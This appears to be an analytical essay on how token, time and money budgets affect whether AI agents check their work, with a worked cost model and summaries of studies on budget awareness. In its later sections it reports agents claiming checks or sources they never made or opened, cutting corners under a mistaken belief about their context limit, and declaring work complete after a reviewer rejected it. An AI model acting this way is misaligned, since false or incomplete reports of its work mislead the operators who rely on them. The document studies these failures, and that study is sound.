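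Switching to **cheaper models** is the best-documented way companies limit spending on agents. A travel company in the SemiAnalysis research switched its default Claude model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and the defence manufacturer turned off Opus 4.8. *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive*, published by 404 Media, includes leaked messages in which several companies plead with employees to use less powerful models. None of this shows that the cheaper models check less. Uber uses cheaper models for subagents, which do parts of a task for a main agent, but has the stronger main model evaluate their work.

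Uber also set the default reasoning effort in its interactive tools to medium, because providers charge more for the text a model writes, including its reasoning, than for the text it reads. Anthropic's account of its effort setting suggests that this would reduce checking on models that normally run at high effort. It would change nothing on Claude Opus 5.5, which already defaults to medium. Medisetty says medium balances cost and quality well for many tasks but doesn't report how often agents ran tests before and after the change.

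Uber's figures also imply that each session contains fewer requests. With the model held constant, the cost per session fell by 52 per cent from its June peak, while the cost per request fell by almost 34 per cent from an earlier peak in April. If both figures cover the same sessions, cheaper requests explain only part of the saving, and the average session must contain at least 27 per cent fewer requests than in June.

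Some of those missing requests may have been checks, but Medisetty offers other explanations. Agents at Uber now use short programs to carry out several steps at once, so an agent waiting on a database query no longer needs a separate call to the model each time it looks to see whether the results are ready. Uber also built a searchable map of its code and data. In one demonstration, an agent with the map found the right table in 38 seconds, while an agent on the same model without the map searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data. Uber presumably chose a flattering example, but it shows that an agent can use far fewer tokens and still get a better answer.

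Long sessions also keep less of their history. Uber's tools automatically compress a conversation when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model could handle a million. Mills describes this as a cap on the session, although the agent can continue from the compressed version. Compression might cause an agent to lose an instruction to run a particular test, but this is an inference, and Medisetty doesn't report any such case.

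The dropped review pass is also an inference, since none of these reports describes a company removing a review to meet a monthly cap. At Uber, an agent called uReview still reviews every proposed code change. Uber tested possible models for it on real changes with known bugs and chose one that was cheaper and scored higher on a measure combining how many bugs a model finds with how many of its warnings are correct.

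If checks disappear, individual engineers may well have dropped them without any decision by the company. Employees already adjust their work to save tokens. Staff at a Dutch consumer and health technology company draft ideas in a Microsoft chatbot that doesn't count towards their allowance, and use Claude or Codex only for the final task. Someone who has just received an 80 per cent alert could tell an agent to skip the full tests. The agent would have no way of knowing that a monthly budget was the reason for the instruction.

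Uber might not notice if its interactive tools made more errors after it set their default effort to medium and showed engineers a running cost. The measures Medisetty lists for these tools cover users, requests, tokens and costs, but not errors. Uber does track quality for the specialised agents it manages centrally, through measures such as how often engineers have to undo a change.

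## Working out what a check is worth

A check uses tokens every time the agent makes it, but it prevents a loss only when the agent has made an error and the check catches it. It is therefore worth making when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per escaped error > cost of the check + expected cost of repair

The expected cost of repair is the price of one repair multiplied by the chance that the check finds something to fix. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) derive a similar rule for agents that pass work along a chain. A stronger check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the loss multiplied by the chance that it catches an error the weaker one would miss. Their rule leaves out repairs, and they tested it only in simulations.

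Suppose an agent gets a task wrong 20 per cent of the time. A check uses 15,000 tokens and catches 75 per cent of the errors, a repair uses 30,000 tokens, and tokens cost $10 a million. Each check then costs 15 cents. It finds an error in 15 per cent of runs, and each repair costs 30 cents, so repairs add an average of 4.5 cents a run. Checking and repairing together cost 19.5 cents a run, or $1.30 for each error caught, so the check saves money if an escaped error would cost more than $1.30 on average.

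Now suppose that an escaped error costs $50 and the operator caps each run at 70,000 tokens. The task fits under the cap, but the task and the check together need 75,000. Over 1,000 runs, the cap has these effects:

| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tokens | $795 | $600 |
| Escaped errors | 50 | 200 |
| Losses from escaped errors | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $3,295 | $10,600 |

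The cap saves $195 and lets through 150 more errors, which cost $7,500.

The 60,000 tokens for the task itself don't affect the break-even point, so an operator can't judge whether the check is worthwhile from the fact that it adds 25 per cent to the cost of the task. Some checks cost far more than the work. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, found that two cheap models could write an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI fact-checker cost more than 20 cents. Paying 20 cents is still sensible if publishing a false article would do enough damage.

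### When to skip the check

The break-even loss rises when errors are rare, the check is weak or the check is expensive.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1.30 |
| The check catches 25% of errors | $3.30 |
| Errors occur in 2% of runs | $10.30 |
| The check takes 300,000 tokens | $20.30 |
| The check also causes a three-minute delay, at $1 a minute | $21.30 |
| Errors occur in 1% of runs and the check catches 25% of them | $60.30 |

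With a loss of $50, the operator should skip the check only in the last case. But many errors cost much less than $50. If the agent is drafting an internal note and a mistake would waste a few seconds of a colleague's time, the operator should skip the check even with the original figures.

Operators rarely know exactly what an error would cost. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) combines running costs, delays and errors in one dollar formula. It suggests trying a range of error costs, because the best choice often stays the same across much of the range. In the original example, the decision is the same whether an escaped error costs $20 or $200. Zellinger and Thomson also used hard mathematics questions to compare models that reason at length with models that don't. The reasoning models were worth their extra cost once a mistake cost more than one cent, or more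 than $10 if each minute of delay cost $10.

Some checks are worth nothing, however large the loss they are meant to prevent. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* and found that agents reran identical tests on unchanged code in 50 to 83 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent and model. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same module error each time. The reruns made up 5.4 per cent of the average task's cost for the agent that wasted the most on them.

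Even a check that looks at something new may not improve the result. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent proposed three possible actions at every step and judged for itself which was best. It solved 75.3 per cent of 500 tasks, compared with 75.5 per cent when it worked without the comparison, and cost 3.35 times as much.

The formula also implies that if every run is equally likely to contain an error, the operator should check either all of them or none. Checking every second run gives half the benefit for half the cost. The statistician W. Edwards Deming had a similar rule for factories. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), under certain conditions a company minimises its total cost by inspecting either every incoming part or none. Checking only some runs makes sense if the operator can tell which are riskier, or wants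 to measure the error rate.

### Why the saving is easier to see

The $195 appears on the next bill, but the $7,500 is spread over weeks and across departments. In the online shop example, support staff might refund customers the agent's code overcharged, and an engineer might spend an afternoon finding the fault. The company probably wouldn't attribute either cost to the token cap, especially if it tracks its agents' spending more closely than their errors.

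An operator can't learn much from individual runs either. In 85 per cent of them, skipping the check doesn't change the result, because the work was already right or the check would have missed the error. Someone who tries a few runs without the check will probably notice only a lower bill, much as the workers Rasmussen described noticed only the time they saved.

An agent may have even less information about the loss than the operator does. A countdown shows how many tokens are left, but the agent has no information about whether a missed error would cost $1 or $5,000 unless someone provides it. If its instructions mention only saving tokens, it has an explicit reason to skip the check and must guess the reasons for making it.

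Training can create a similar imbalance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that developers who want shorter responses typically reward a model for accuracy and subtract a penalty for length. An error can lower the reward much more than extra tokens do. In the baseline reward scheme in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026), the length penalty is at most a tenth of the point that a correct answer earns. But an error affects the reward only if the scoring detects it, whereas every token is easy to count. The balance between accuracy and length is also set in training, so it doesn't reflect how much an error would matter to a particular operator.

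Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary length penalties also don't distinguish a useful check from a redundant one. They trained a small model with slightly lower penalties on reasoning and slightly higher ones on repeated sentences. Its responses were 3 per cent shorter than the baseline's and just as accurate. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that a model penalised for each token may stop writing out its reasoning altogether late in training.

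### Getting more from the same tokens

So far the example has treated the check's cost and catch rate as fixed, but an operator may be able to improve both. The clearest evidence is in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, for which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 500 practice websites for training web agents. Many of the sites looked plausible but had broken links, conflicting prices or missing buttons, and only 48.6 per cent of the tasks on them were possible to complete. The researchers compared several ways of finding and repairing the defects.

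| Method | Tokens per website | Feasible tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with no language model | 0 | 53.2% |
| One GPT-4 checker looking for every kind of defect | 41,800 | 70.4% |
| Five separate checks and a majority vote | 207,400 | 79.6% |
| Coordinated specialists, limited to about the same tokens as one checker | 42,500 | 87.4% |
| Coordinated specialists, without that limit | 116,400 | 94.8% |

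The specialists divide the work by type of defect. When one finds a fault, it asks only those whose areas the fault might affect to recheck the relevant parts of the site. If a link is broken, for example, the specialist in task feasibility checks whether users can still complete their purchases. The system then starts its repairs with the faults that affect the most other parts of the site. This cut the share of tasks that remained impossible from 29.6 to 12.6 per cent, using under 2 per cent more tokens than the single checker. Voting used about five times as many tokens as the single checker and achieved less than the coordinated specialists.

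The comparison covers the repairs as well as the checks, so better checking may not explain the whole gain. The checkers used GPT-4, an old model, and examined generated websites instead of an agent's own work. But the result still shows that an operator may be able to improve checking without paying for more tokens.

Choosing the right moment for a check can also help. In a preliminary study, Zou and colleagues had a coding agent compare possible actions only at the closing steps of a task, which made up 4 per cent of all steps. It solved 76.6 per cent of tasks at 1.29 times the cost of working without comparisons. Comparing at every step solved 76.0 per cent at 2.32 times the cost. The difference in tasks solved is too small to mean much. Comparing at regular intervals did not bring the same benefit, so the timing seems to matter. However, a hard cap tends to cut off the closing steps.

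An agent can also reduce the resources needed to check its work. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) borrows an idea from chip designers, who add structures to a chip solely so they can test it quickly. A language model could similarly state its intermediate claims in a form that a tool can test with little compute. In the worked example, if such a tool had reduced the check from 15,000 tokens to 5,000, the check would have fitted under the 70,000-token cap, although a repair would still have needed more.

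### What the formula leaves out

**Correlated errors.** Suppose the operator adds a second check that also catches 75 per cent of errors. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it will catch about 37 of the 50 errors that still escape in 1,000 runs and prevent losses of nearly $1,900. If both checks miss the same errors, the second will catch none of the 50 and waste $150. Anand and Singh warn that the results in their model that assume independent errors may not hold for correlated ones.

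Errors by the same model are often correlated. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. Thirty-four per cent of the values on which all ten runs agreed were wrong. Across five benchmarks, choosing among the ten runs by majority vote raised the average score only from 49.6 to 50.4. Having the same model check the claims against source files and other evidence raised the score to 53.7, or to 56.1 when the model could also revise the work. In about 70 per cent of the shared errors that the checker missed, it had tested a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step.

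Changing the method makes shared errors less common but doesn't eliminate them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) looked at pairs of wrong attempts by a model to describe formally what a program should do. On one benchmark, the two attempts were wrong in the same way 25 per cent of the time when both used the same formal language and 22 per cent when they used different ones. On another, the figure fell from 10 to 6 per cent.

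The 75 per cent catch rate in the example may be too optimistic when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small vision models to check their own answers to questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71 per cent of the wrong ones. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much, because the model repeated the error in 79 per cent of cases.

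A catch rate of 29 per cent would raise the break-even loss in the example only to $2.89, so the check would still be well worth making if a missed error caused a $50 loss. But the check would miss 142 errors in 1,000 runs, instead of the 50 the operator expected. An operator who trusts the higher catch rate may decide that nobody needs to review the work afterwards.

The catch rate may also fall as agents improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, because their wrong answers tend to be consistent and well structured.

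The way an operator words a check can greatly change how many errors it catches, and sometimes how many false alarms it raises. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models asked to find missing steps in reasoning caught 31 per cent with a generic prompt and 79 per cent with one that listed types of error. Both prompts raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the sound reasoning. A third prompt caught 90 per cent but raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

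In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would raise the break-even loss only from $1.30 to $1.62 if each alarm led to a 30-cent repair. If each alarm instead took $20 of a person's time, the break-even loss would be about $42. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of runs contained errors, the same check would produce about 26 false alarms for every error it caught. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, concludes for this reason that checking with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

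An average loss per error can hide a few very large losses. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts, which they put at about $500,000 each. Their figures imply that about one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a payout, for an average of $333 per error. They also give a rounder estimate of $1,000. Neither figure includes the harm to patients who never sue.

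Suppose an agent's errors followed the same pattern. Skipping the check in 10,000 runs would save $1,950 and let through 1,500 more errors. On average, one of those errors would cost $500,000. But there is a 37 per cent chance that none would, and the operator would then have 10,000 runs of apparent evidence that the check was unnecessary. A large hospital group might treat such payouts as a running cost of $333 per error. A small company that one payout could bankrupt has good reason to pay more for checks than the average loss they prevent, as people do when they buy insurance.

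## Judging whether an agent can pace itself

In the worked example, the task used 60,000 tokens and the check another 15,000. An agent with a budget of 80,000 could do both, but only if it kept 15,000 for the check. The harness can show the agent how many tokens it has left, as Anthropic's task-budget countdown does. The agent still has to estimate how many tokens the remaining work will take, and whether it can finish at all. Researchers have found that many agents have little of this ability, which is known as budget awareness.

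### Estimating what a task still needs

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested budget awareness in *BAGEN* by replaying agents' own work to them. They had a model carry out a task with no budget limit and recorded how much each turn used. They then showed the same model the record up to a given turn, along with its usage so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare that it could no longer succeed within the budget. Because the run was already over, the researchers knew the correct answer at every turn, and the tokens used for estimating didn't add to the task's total.

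A useful range has to contain the true figure and be fairly narrow. If the agent actually needed *R* more tokens and gave a range from *L* to *H* that contained *R*, it scored

1 − (*H* − *L*) / *R*

with a minimum of zero. A range that missed *R* also scored zero. An agent that needed 20,000 more tokens would score 0.5 for a range of 15,000 to 25,000. It would score nothing for 10,000 to 18,000, which is too low, or for 5,000 to 45,000, which is too wide to plan with.

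Lin and colleagues distinguish internal budgets, which a model uses up by processing text, from external budgets such as money and time, which it uses up by acting. They tested internal budgets on Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, questions that take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench, a set of real software faults from GitHub. For external budgets, they built Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor with limits on cost, time and storage space. The five models tested were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. All ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they might estimate better at higher effort.

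In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. Models that were weaker at a task tended to give more optimistic estimates for it.

Success at a task was also a poor guide to how well a model estimated its cost. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time, but only 23.1 per cent of its ranges contained the true cost. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often (71.1 per cent), but more of its ranges contained the true cost (36.5 per cent). Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, which they describe in one place as between success and how often the ranges contained the true cost, and in another as between success and correctly predicting whether the task was feasible. The exact figure therefore deserves less weight than the overall pattern. An operator can't assume that a more capable model will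 also be better at pacing itself.

Optimistic estimates of the remaining work are especially likely to leave too few tokens for checks, because agents often check last. Suppose the agent with 80,000 tokens has used 30,000. The rest of the task will take another 30,000 and the check 15,000, which leaves 5,000 to spare. If the agent estimates that the rest of the task will take only 20,000, it will expect to have 15,000 to spare and might use 12,000 of that to read more files. It will then finish the task with 8,000 tokens left, about half of what the check needs. The risk to checks is an inference, since Lin and colleagues didn't study checks and their models never had to act on their estimates. An agent could reduce this risk by checking as it goes, or by keeping a larger reserve than it expects to need.

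### Stopping runs that will fail

An agent that recognises a hopeless task early can stop and leave the money for something else. The models in *BAGEN* usually recognised it late. In failed runs, with 60 per cent of the budget spent, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness had ended each run the first time the model declared success impossible, it would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

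One likely reason the savings are so large, even though the alarms come late, is that the rule acts on a single alarm, even if the model would have reversed its judgment a turn later. Results also differ widely between environments, which the overall figures don't show.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False alarms, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 4–15% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
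| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Search questions | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |

Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so the researchers set targets that half the runs would miss. The search runs were so short that three of the five models saved nothing. The SWE-bench figures are the most relevant for someone who runs coding agents, although they come from only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

Sonnet 4.6 failed about 31 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, and the rule would have saved 45 per cent of the tokens the model used on those failed tasks. If every run used 60,000 tokens, as in the worked example, the rule would save about 8,500 tokens per run on average, more than half of what a check uses.

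A separate monitor can flag a failing run so that the agent doesn't have to. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes one that stops coding runs it predicts will fail. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, it reduced the total tokens used by agents running Qwen3.6-27B, including tokens from successful runs, by about a fifth. The monitor added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

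### Showing an agent its remaining budget

Some agents have the opposite problem and stop with most of their budget unused. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, tested a plain search agent on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web research. The agent could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit on each. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made about 14 searches per question whether it was allowed 30 or 100. It stopped because it concluded that it had an adequate answer or was stuck, and it wasn't told how many searches remained.

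The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent, after every tool call, how much of each allowance it has used and has left. With 100 searches allowed, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. With only 10 allowed, the agent with the tracker did about as well as the agent without it did with 100, and cost 31 per cent less.

| Agent | Searches allowed | Searches made | Correct answers | Cost per question |
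|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Plain | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Plain | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Two percentage points is a small gain, and individual results varied by about a point between runs. But accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

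Besides counting, the tracker gives the agent opening instructions on how to behave at each level of budget. With at least 70 per cent left, the agent should search broadly. With 10 to 30 per cent left, it should either run one focused search to verify a critical fact or finalise its answer, and below 10 per cent it should search only if essential. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the count from that of the instructions. An operator who copied the instructions would also be telling the agent to give up nearly all checking once the budget was almost gone.

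A newer test in the same paper used Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of faults the agent fixed from 36.8 to 55.4 per cent, at almost the same cost. Both versions made about 46 calls on average, so many runs without the tracker probably hit the limit before the agent submitted a fix. The tracker probably helped the coding agent by showing that its budget was running out, whereas it helped the search agent by showing that plenty was left.

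### Accept, continue or change course

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which uses the remaining budget to decide what to do after each self-check. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking module marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.

Suppose the agent must identify a novelist who was born in Trieste, trained as a chemist and won a chess tournament. If the agent has evidence for all three, the module accepts the answer. If it has found nothing about chess but the rest fits, the module has it keep looking, provided there is enough budget. If a page shows that the novelist trained as a lawyer, or if the budget is too low to fix the current attempt, the module has the agent drop this line of research and try another. Before the next attempt, the module summarizes what went wrong so that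 the agent doesn't repeat the same searches.

Liu and colleagues measured what checking contributed by using a version of BATS that stops at the first answer its checking module accepts. Removing that module lowered accuracy from 18.7 to 15.4 per cent on BrowseComp, from 39.1 to 37.7 per cent on a Chinese set of similar questions, and from 23.0 to 22.0 per cent on HLE-Search, whose questions contain fewer details to verify. On the two smaller sets, the Chinese one and HLE-Search, removing the planning module lowered accuracy more than removing the checking module did.

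After accepting an answer, the full version of BATS keeps making new attempts until the budget runs out, and a model then picks the best of the accepted answers. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7 to 24.6 per cent. Apart from chance variation, the gain of about six points must come from questions where the module had first accepted a wrong answer, so its approval is far from a guarantee. If the module never accepts anything, BATS returns its most recent answer anyway, so an operator would need to record whether each answer had passed the check.

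Full BATS was more accurate than the plain agent but cost roughly eleven times as much, at about $1.10 and 87 searches per question. It was still more cost-effective than a simpler system that ran an agent several times and took the most common answer. On the Chinese questions, BATS reached 37 per cent accuracy for about 23 cents, while the simpler system cost more than twice as much for a similar result.

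### Stopping too early and too late

More recent agents still leave large budgets unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8, six days and $3,000 of model use to write a research paper. Both finished with more than half the money unspent, although they could check their spending at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing agent had rejected the paper again. Human experts rejected both papers, partly because the agents drew broad conclusions from small experiments.

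Agents can therefore do thin work for reasons other than a lack of money or time. These agents had a budget, could check it, and had a reviewer telling them that their work wasn't good enough. Another $3,000 would probably have changed little.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began testing its preferred solution on a larger scale. It used the last few hundred dollars on a couple of drafts of the paper. This is a single run, but the later stages of the project ran short of money, much as optimistic planning would predict.

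Both problems also appear in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools. The harness stopped 21 of 60 runs at the limit of 5 million tokens, and some of those agents did substantially better when the researchers reran them without the limit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often declared its work complete early in the run.

Coding agents often keep working after they have solved the problem. For *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved every version of the code that agents produced on SWE-bench and similar tasks, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each one. The median share of steps that came after the first correct fix was 54 per cent in Claude Haiku 5.5's successful runs and 36 per cent in GPT-6 Luna's. The researchers classified these later steps for some of the models and found that 48 to 63 per cent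 were spent on checking. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted faulty code.

Some of those steps were justified, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests. Like the agent in the online shop, they had to check without knowing what they would find. Cim and colleagues measure how much an agent with perfect knowledge could save, which is more than any real agent could save safely.

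### Working to a time limit

Time is harder for a model to track than tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model processes tokens but has no direct access to how long they take to produce. It has to infer elapsed time from clues such as timestamps or get the time from a tool.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. Fable mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked about 12 times as long.

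Agents that finished on time didn't always use the time well. The researchers read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. Near the end of 11 runs, Astra was still improving the result or waiting for a necessary job. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in the other 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. For all three models, scores were higher with the longest time limit than with the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

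Before starting a task, these agents usually overestimated how long it would take. Their forecasts were too high for 83 per cent of tasks with Sol, 66 per cent with Astra and 63 per cent with Fable. *BAGEN* found the opposite, that agents were too optimistic. However, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used newer models at maximum reasoning effort and asked about minutes before the work began, while Lin and colleagues asked mostly about tokens partway through. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters. Pessimism could also lead to fewer checks, because an agent that expects to run out of time may skip a test it had time to run.

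The agents were much better at judging how long a finished task had taken, as long as they could see timestamps and similar clues. Removing these clues increased Sol's typical error from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4. Operators who limit working time should therefore make sure the agent can see a clock.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

Training can improve budget awareness, though some parts of it are easier to teach than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simple Sokoban puzzles. Its accuracy at judging whether it could finish within the budget rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. It also estimated a range for the number of tokens it still needed, and the share of these ranges that contained the true number rose from 10.5 to only 47 per cent. Training it to give much wider ranges raised that share to around 90 per cent or more, but some ranges spanned up to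 2,000 tokens in a puzzle with a budget of 2,500.

The same model exceeded 47 per cent on search questions (57 per cent) and on costs in Warehouse (79 per cent), after separate training on each. On SWE-bench, the task closest to everyday coding work, it produced no usable ranges.

Developers can also train an agent to stay within its budget without asking it for estimates. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models at every turn how much budget they had left. Even with this information, the untrained models succeeded within a 36-step budget only 37 and 19 per cent of the time on a set of everyday app tasks. Training them with rewards that penalised overspending generally improved these results, and the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks not used in training.

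One simple training scheme gave no reward to a run that went over budget, even if the agent solved the task. A harsher scheme gave such runs a negative reward, so an agent earned more by failing within budget than by solving the task over budget. Agents trained under the harsher scheme generally kept to their budgets best, but they solved fewer tasks within them. On average, the share they solved at each budget was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method, compared with 3.3 for the simple scheme.

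Lamb and colleagues also found that trained agents did more in each step when they had fewer steps. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls to other software per step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Combining calls saves steps, but it may give the agent fewer chances to look at one result before making the next call. The researchers measured success and spending, but did not report whether the agents checked their work less often.

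## Judging whether a tight budget makes an agent check less

Suppose the operator of the online shop gives the agent a small budget and gets back untested code. The agent may have run out of tokens before it reached the tests, or it may have had enough tokens to run them and skipped them. It may have fixed only the discount and said that it had left the refunds alone. Or it may have reported that the tests passed without running them. Skipping tests it had enough tokens to run comes closest to the trade-off Hollnagel describes in people. An operator who sees only the finished code can't tell which of these happened.

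| Effect of the budget | What the agent's record shows | What its summary tells the operator |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts the agent off | The run stops at the limit, perhaps halfway through a test | Often nothing, because the agent never wrote one |
| The agent drops checks | The run ends normally, with no test after the last edit | Perhaps nothing about testing |
| The agent openly narrows the task | Part of the request is missing, but the agent may have checked the rest | What it left out |
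| The agent claims checks it didn't make | No test appears in the record | That the tests passed |

Narrowing the task can leave an agent enough tokens for checks. In the worked example, the task and the check together needed 75,000 tokens and the cap was 70,000. An agent that left out 5,000 tokens of work, and said so, could still have checked everything it handed over. Anthropic warns that Claude may narrow a task drastically when the budget is far too small, but an operator who knows what is missing can raise the budget and ask for the rest.

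### Running out before the check

Time limits stop some agents from checking their work. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) studied three coding agents that wrote software tests in Java and Python, using stand-ins for other parts of the program. Each agent had to write a test, run it and repair it if it failed. With more time, more of each agent's tests ran in both languages. The paper concludes that many failures under short limits happened because agents hadn't finished this cycle, not because they couldn't write a working test.

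Some agents used few extra tokens when given more time, because an agent that finishes early doesn't use up its limit. With 600 seconds, one agent used almost no more tokens on Python than with less time, and on Java it used fewer on average. But a test that runs can still check the wrong thing. With 300 seconds on Java, the agents scored an average of 84 per cent for the stand-ins they created, but only 62 per cent for the assertions about how the code should use them.

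An agent can also run out of budget while it is still checking. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write verifiers, which are programs that judge whether another agent has completed a task. Each agent has a single allowance for running things, whether to explore the environment or to test its verifier. On two types of task, most runs at high reasoning effort used up this allowance. An operator who raises an agent's effort without raising its allowance may therefore leave less for testing.

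Eight of the verifiers, for banking and retail tasks, had never fully passed a test with an example they should have accepted. In one case, the test failed because the budget had run out. All eight agents said in their final responses that they had never got a complete pass. In the researchers' evaluation, these verifiers rejected all 72 examples they should have accepted. The budget didn't directly cause those rejections, since the evaluation had its own allowance. An operator who read the agents' final responses would still have known not to rely on the verifiers.

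### Claiming checks that never happened

Agents sometimes claim checks they didn't make even when their budget isn't restricted. Geng and Liu (2026) found in *Parthenon Law* that agents doing legal work claimed to have covered sources they had never opened. Some cited spreadsheets they hadn't looked at.

Coding agents seem to make false claims of verification less often than an operator might fear. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Codex reviewed 74 records in which an agent had marked its work as verified. Codex saw the evidence from each run but not the official scores. It found support for 56 of the claims, contradictory evidence for 2, and ambiguous evidence for 16. The share of false claims could therefore be from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones were false.

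That study didn't test budget pressure, so it gives only a rough baseline. An operator who cuts a budget and then finds a false claim shouldn't assume that the cut caused it. A fair test would compare the number of false claims on the same tasks before and after the cut.

### Acting on a mistaken belief about the limit

The most suggestive evidence that agents drop checks voluntarily comes from Cognition, the company behind Devin. In 2025 it noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently near the end of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model began summarizing its work and making quicker decisions. It also cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even if it had plenty left. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently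 too low.

Cognition fixed this by turning on a test version with a million-token window but capping the model's use at 200,000 tokens, the size of its ordinary window. The model then behaved normally and stopped taking shortcuts, though the main change was in how much space it appeared to have.

This suggests that the model's belief about its limit caused the shortcuts. It rushed when it had ample space and stopped rushing when Cognition gave it a larger window that it couldn't fully use, so an actual shortage of space can't explain the behavior. The evidence is informal. Nolan gives no count of skipped tests, and the million-token version may have differed from the ordinary one in other ways. Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 often checked its work as it went, more than earlier models did, so a model can be aware of a limit and still check its work often.

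Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. An engineer there describes "context anxiety" as a model's tendency to wrap up work early as it approaches its perceived context limit. If lack of space were the cause, having the harness replace older parts of the conversation with a summary should have fixed the problem, because it frees up space. With Sonnet 4.5, this wasn't enough. The harness had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one, which used more tokens and took longer.

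If an agent's belief about its remaining budget matters this much, an inaccurate countdown, such as one that subtracts earlier usage twice, could make it skip checks it has plenty of tokens for. Hiding the limit has the opposite risk. A model that believes it has a million tokens, when it really has 200,000, has no reason to save any for a final check.

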